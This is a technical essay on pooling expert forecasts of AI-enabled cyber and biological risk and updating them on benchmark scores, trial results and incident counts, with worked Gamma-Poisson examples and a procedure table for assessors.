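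The order of pooling and updating would matter if the assessor also asked the experts how likely an AI system was to reach a given benchmark level within a year. Suppose one expert gives harm a probability of 0.3 at that level and another gives it 0.1, so the pooled figure is 0.2. Suppose also that they put the probability of reaching the level at 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. Pooling their full distributions and then updating on the score would raise the first expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 and the pooled probability of harm to 0.25. Averaging their probabilities of harm at that level would still give 0.2.

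One weakness of the lookup is that the experts answered questions about tasks, but evaluators publish percentages, so someone has to match each percentage to a task. Murray and colleagues matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench to a task called Labyrinth Linguist. For BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, they matched a score of 12.5% to a task called Paddle. Real systems sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one, so another analyst could choose a different task and get different answers from the same experts.

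Once an AI system can solve the hardest task that the experts' answers cover, further progress no longer changes the estimate, however much more dangerous the system becomes. The answers can also go out of date, because an expert who imagined a powerful system arriving in several years may have imagined better defences too. The sample question in the methodology paper is about "a theoretical LLM" and doesn't specify when it would arrive.

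### A result the experts did not expect

A study of biological risk asked experts when they expected AI to achieve the results that their conditional estimates assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The institute's memo on the same study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies that AI had to achieve this result in the first quarter of 2026.

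Working with SecureBio, one of the test's developers, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

The two risk figures also put a rough limit on how probable the result seemed. Let p be the probability of the result by early 2026, and x the risk without it. If one person held both median opinions, then

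$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1-p) \times x$$

Since x can't be negative, p is at most 20%. If x is 0.2%, p is about 8%. The medians may come from different people, so these figures are only indications, but they fit a panel that thought the result was years away.

Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% is the natural response, and it amounts to updating before pooling. Each participant's estimate changes to the one they gave for this case, and all participants still count equally. Pooling first would give more weight to those who had thought the result likely. Suppose one expert gave the result a 40% probability and puts the risk at 3% if it happens, while another gave it 5% and puts the risk at 0.5%. The average after updating is 1.75%, but pooling first gives 2.72%.

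The difference could also have the opposite sign. An expert may have expected the result because the test seemed easy, and for the same reason may consider it weak evidence about the risk. If we swap the two risk estimates, their average is still 1.75%, but pooling before updating gives 0.78%. To tell which case applies, an assessor needs each expert's probability for the result as well as their risk estimate.

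There is also more evidence now than the condition describes. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 52% for the Beam model, which tied it for third place among 13 models. The 1.5% estimate applies to any AI that matched the top team, whether narrowly or easily, so an assessor who wants to use the higher score has no separate estimate for it.

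The experts' estimates of safeguards can't simply be added, either. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, a reduction of about two thirds. Applying the same reduction to the 1.5% gives about 0.5%, but the experts gave the 1.5% for a different condition, under which the safeguards might work better or worse.

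### What happened when forecasters saw the evidence

Conditional answers are predictions of how experts will react to evidence, and people don't always react as they predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tracked how a panel updated on real evidence. The nonprofit Active Site had run a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Before seeing the result, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

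The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

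If all the forecasters had applied the same likelihood ratio to this yes/no question, their probabilities would all have moved in the same direction. But nine rose, so some forecasters either read the trial differently or had learned something else in the meantime. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so the second survey doesn't isolate the effect of the trial. Calculating a likelihood ratio of about two thirds from the two medians would attribute to the whole panel a reading that many members did not share.

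Pooling first would probably have lowered the estimate further. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it, so giving them more weight would lower the pooled estimate. But these differences are small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where a quarter of the forecasters started at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. The accuracy ranking also came from 12 questions about the trial, so it isn't the same as a ranking by the probability each person gave to the main result.

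Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would react to a repeat of the trial with newer AI models. The median risk would be 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group did. Like the answers to SaferAI's questions about benchmark scores, these give the assessor estimates for several possible results in advance, so the assessor won't have to invent a likelihood after seeing the real one.

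### Two attacks in a year

Counts of real attacks are different because each expert's estimates already imply how probable any count is. Suppose that Experts A and B estimate the average number of successful attacks of one type per year, written λ. Each describes their uncertainty with a Gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with two settings called the shape and the rate. The height of the curve at λ is proportional to

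$$\lambda^{\text{shape}-1}\,e^{-\text{rate}\times\lambda}$$

and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Expert A's distribution has a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.2, so its mean is 10 attacks. Expert B's has a shape of 2 and a rate of 1, so its mean is 2. The experts have equal weights, and the linear pool's mean is 6.

Two attacks then occur in a year. If attacks happen independently, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly two as λ²e^(−λ)/2. Both experts accept this, so they share a likelihood. Multiplying a Gamma curve by that likelihood adds 2 to the shape and 1 to the rate. Expert A's mean falls from 10 to 4/1.2, or 3.33, and Expert B's stays at 4/2, or 2. Updating first and then averaging the two means gives 2.67.

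To update after pooling, the assessor needs each expert's predictive probability, which is the Poisson formula averaged over that expert's distribution. This is 0.058 for Expert A, who expected many more attacks, and 0.188 for Expert B. Updating the pooled distribution therefore lowers Expert A's weight from 0.5 to 0.236, and the expected number of attacks is 2.31.

The logarithmic pool averages the exponents of the two curves, which gives a Gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.6. Its mean is 3.33 before the evidence. Updating raises the shape to 4 and the rate to 1.6, which lowers the mean to 2.50. Updating each curve first and then pooling gives the same result.

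The size and direction of the gap depend on the count:

| Attacks in the year | Expert A's weight after pooling first | Linear, pool first | Linear, update first | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.87 | 4.67 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.79 | 8.00 | 7.50 |

Expert A always has the higher posterior mean but gains weight only if there are five or more attacks. Linear pooling before updating therefore gives a lower estimate than linear pooling after updating if the year is quiet, and a higher one if it is bad. Because the experts' shape parameters are equal, the logarithmic estimate is the harmonic mean of their updated estimates. This is always lower than the arithmetic mean, so after a bad year the logarithmic estimate is below both linear ones.

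With two attacks, the linear figures differ by about 15%, but a safety threshold may depend on the chance of an unusually bad year. The probability of ten or more attacks in the following year is 0.65% if the assessor pools first, 1.18% if the experts update first and 0.56% with the logarithmic pool. The order changes this figure by a factor of nearly two because most of the risk comes from Expert A, whose weight depends on the order.

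More data would shrink the gap. If 20 attacks occurred over ten years, the experts' means would be 2.16 and 2.00, and every method would give a figure between them. This assumes λ stays constant for ten years, which is unlikely if attackers keep getting better AI systems. An assessor who therefore uses only recent data will usually have too little to make the order of pooling and updating irrelevant.

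### Adding a count to a simulation

The SaferAI network has no obvious way to use an incident count. Murray and colleagues write that it "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as working out the probability of success at one step from success at another. They built it to calculate the overall probability of a successful attack, and their simulation runs forwards, from the benchmark level to the damage.

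An assessor can still use an incident count by reweighting the finished runs. Each run contains a number of attackers, a number of attempts per attacker and a probability of success, and their product is λ, the expected number of successes. The run's weight is the Poisson probability of the observed count given that λ. Runs that made the count more likely then have more influence on every average, including the average damage.

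Weighting simulated runs by how well they fit an evaluation result pools the experts' probabilities before updating, as does discarding the runs that don't match. To update first, the assessor rescales the weights so that each expert's runs again have the same total. This takes one extra line of code, but it is impossible if the simulation didn't record which expert each run came from.

The logarithmic pool takes more work because it multiplies the heights of the experts' curves at each value of λ, and the runs supply only scattered points. The assessor has to fit a curve to each expert's runs before combining them, and the result depends on how well the curves fit in the tails.

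Murray and colleagues' ranges represent the experts' uncertainty about average values, so the simulation leaves out chance variation from year to year. The Poisson formula also has to supply that variation. If real attacks come in bursts, counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows, and a single year's count is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month of 2025. An assessor could count this as one attack or as 17. In the Gamma example, the logarithmic pool's estimate would be 1.88 with one attack and 11.88 with 17. Counting 17 means treating the attacks as independent although one person carried them all out, while counting one leaves out 16 victims. Experts who estimate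 the number of attacks without agreeing on what counts as one attack don't have a common likelihood for the count.

### When some attacks go unreported

Most counts of attacks are also incomplete. A company that pays a ransom may never report the attack, and investigators may not notice that an attacker used AI. If a fraction r of attacks becomes known, the number of known attacks follows the Poisson formula with an average of rλ instead of λ.

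When the experts agree on r, the order of pooling and updating makes little difference. Suppose they both think that half of all attacks come to light, and two reports arrive. The linear pool gives 4.06 attacks a year if the assessor pools first and 4.19 if the experts update first, while the logarithmic pool gives 3.64 in either order. These estimates are higher than before because, at this value of r, two reports correspond to about four attacks.

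Now suppose Expert B thinks every attack is reported and Expert A thinks only a quarter are. After the same two reports, Expert B estimates 2 attacks a year and Expert A estimates 8.89. Linear pooling then gives 5.44, and logarithmic pooling gives 3.27. An assessor who pools before updating has to choose one reporting rate for both experts. Logarithmic pooling then gives 2.50 with a rate of 100% and 4.71 with a rate of 25%. It gives 3.27 only with a rate of 62.5%, the average of the experts' two rates.

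For the linear pool, the assumed reporting rate affects the result far more than whether the assessor pools before or after updating. Pooling first gives 2.31 if the assessor assumes complete reporting and 7.21 if they assume that a quarter of attacks are reported. With complete reporting, updating first gives 2.67.

The remedy is to treat r as another unknown and ask the experts about it. For example, the reporting rate might be either 100% or 25%, with Expert A giving these probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and Expert B giving them 0.8 and 0.2. Each world is now a pair of a number of attacks and a reporting rate, and both experts accept the same probability of two reports in each world. Because they have a common likelihood again, the logarithmic pool gives 3.47 whether the assessor pools before or after updating.

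This works only if the experts leave some room for doubt, because two experts who were certain of different reporting rates would each rule out the other's rate. The same count could also come from a few attacks that are usually reported or from many that rarely are, so the final estimate depends heavily on what the experts believed about reporting beforehand. Better information about the reporting rate r, such as from a survey of victims, may improve the estimate more than another year of counts.

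Another option is to ask the experts to forecast the reported figure itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey did this with cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. An assessor can check these forecasts even if the experts disagree about how many victims don't report their losses. But that disagreement matters again if the assessor wants to infer total losses from the FBI's figure.

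### Merging the experts before the data arrive

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, and their method pools the experts' probabilities before updating on new evidence. They recommend a structured elicitation protocol that produces a single probability distribution for each quantity. The analyst enters that distribution into the network and later updates it on field data. The method treats the experts' opinion as if it came from a certain number of observations, so the more confident the experts are, the more data it takes to move the estimate.

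For example, suppose the experts' merged opinion is that 30% of phishing emails succeed, and that this opinion counts as 20 observations, equivalent to 6 successes in 20 attempts. If a field test finds 10 successes in 80 attempts, the total is 16 in 100, and the estimate falls to 16%. If the opinion counted as 80 observations, the total would be 34 in 160 and the estimate would be about 21%.

An imaginary sample size makes the experts' influence easy to see, but its accuracy depends on how well they judge their own confidence. SaferAI's experts varied widely in whether they gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. If some of them were overconfident, a network that used their stated confidence without adjustment would update too slowly on real data.

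Merging the opinions into one curve also discards the disagreement between the experts. Suppose an assessor replaces the linear pool of Experts A and B with a single Gamma distribution that has the same mean, 6, and the same variance, 42. After two attacks its mean is 2.50, which matches the logarithmic pool only by coincidence. After ten attacks it is 9.50, against 7.50 for the logarithmic pool and 9.79 for the linear pool it was meant to represent. Updating the single curve can't shift weight between the experts, and nobody can reconstruct their separate opinions from it.

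### The cost of asking again

The most direct way to update before pooling is to show the experts the new evidence and ask them for new estimates. SaferAI estimates that eliciting one full scenario costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, and new benchmark scores could arrive before the experts finished.

The assessor can often avoid most of this work by asking only about what has changed. News about the number of attackers affects only one of the ransomware model's ten factors, so each expert gives five new estimates instead of 50, or one if the assessor only needs an estimate for the current level of AI ability. If the experts accepted a likelihood in advance, the assessor can calculate their new probabilities and ask them only to confirm the result.

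SaferAI also tested a cheaper substitute for human experts, an AI model that simulates five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system. Simulated experts might therefore help update the probability of a step, but using them to update a count of attacks would mix the effect of the evidence with their tendency to give low numbers.

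### Checking the models against real attacks

SaferAI has not yet tested its risk models on real incident data. Its checks so far have mainly compared one set of judgements with another. In one check, a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the team had secretly replaced with false ones, and objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and could recognise implausible values, but experts can still agree on a wrong value.

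The methodology paper describes several possible improvements. The team hopes to publish predictions of trial results before the trials take place and to compare its models with data from security companies. One model predicts that the number of ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for those companies to see. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage did not rise, the team would have to review its estimates.

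Incident counts are hard to interpret because AI systems improve while the counts are coming in. A rise in attacks could reflect a model released this month, an older one that attackers have finally learned to use, or something unrelated to AI. The team suggests tracking both the best freely downloadable models and the best commercial ones, since criminals may use either. Two experts who attribute the same rise to different causes will update by different amounts, even if they accept the count as accurate.

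Jackson and colleagues propose a similar check: give the network the information that was available before an incident and see whether it predicts what happened. They also note that there is little or no data on incidents involving AI. When such data arrive, the assessor should calculate each expert's predictive probability as well as the pool's. In the Gamma example, the linear pool gave two attacks a probability of 0.123. From that figure alone, the assessor couldn't tell that one expert's probability was more than three times the other's.

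The table gives a procedure for each kind of evidence. The procedures are for an assessor who has kept each expert's answers separately and chosen the pool before seeing the evidence.

| Evidence | Do the experts share a likelihood? | Does the order matter? | Recommended procedure | What to record at elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the experts answered questions about | They don't need one | No, if nobody gave the score a probability | Look up each expert's answers for that score, then pool them | Answers for every level, including levels no AI system has reached; the rule for converting scores into levels |
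| Score on a different benchmark | Usually not | Yes | Ask again about the factors the benchmark bears on | Each expert's reasons, and what they think current AI systems can do |
| Pass-or-fail evaluation | Yes, if they accept the test's error rates | Yes for a linear pool, no for a logarithmic one | Update each expert with the agreed likelihood ratio, then pool; if they disagree, use each expert's own ratio | Each expert's prior, and the probability they give each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false |
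| Trial of people working with and without AI | Often for the success rate in the trial, less often for real-world harm | Yes for a linear pool; for a logarithmic pool, only if they read the trial differently | Use the experts' advance answers for the observed result, then ask them to confirm | Risk estimates for several possible results, and the probability of each result |
| Complete count of attacks | Yes, if they agree on what counts as one attack and how attacks cluster | Yes for a linear pool, no for a logarithmic one | Update each expert's distribution for the yearly number, then pool | Full distributions for the yearly number, the unit of counting, and the expert behind each simulation run |
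| Incomplete count of attacks | Only if they agree on the reporting rate or treat it as unknown | Yes for a linear pool; for a logarithmic pool, only if the reporting rate is in dispute and left out of the worlds | Pool the number of attacks and the reporting rate together with a logarithmic pool | Each expert's joint distribution for the number of attacks and the share that becomes known |
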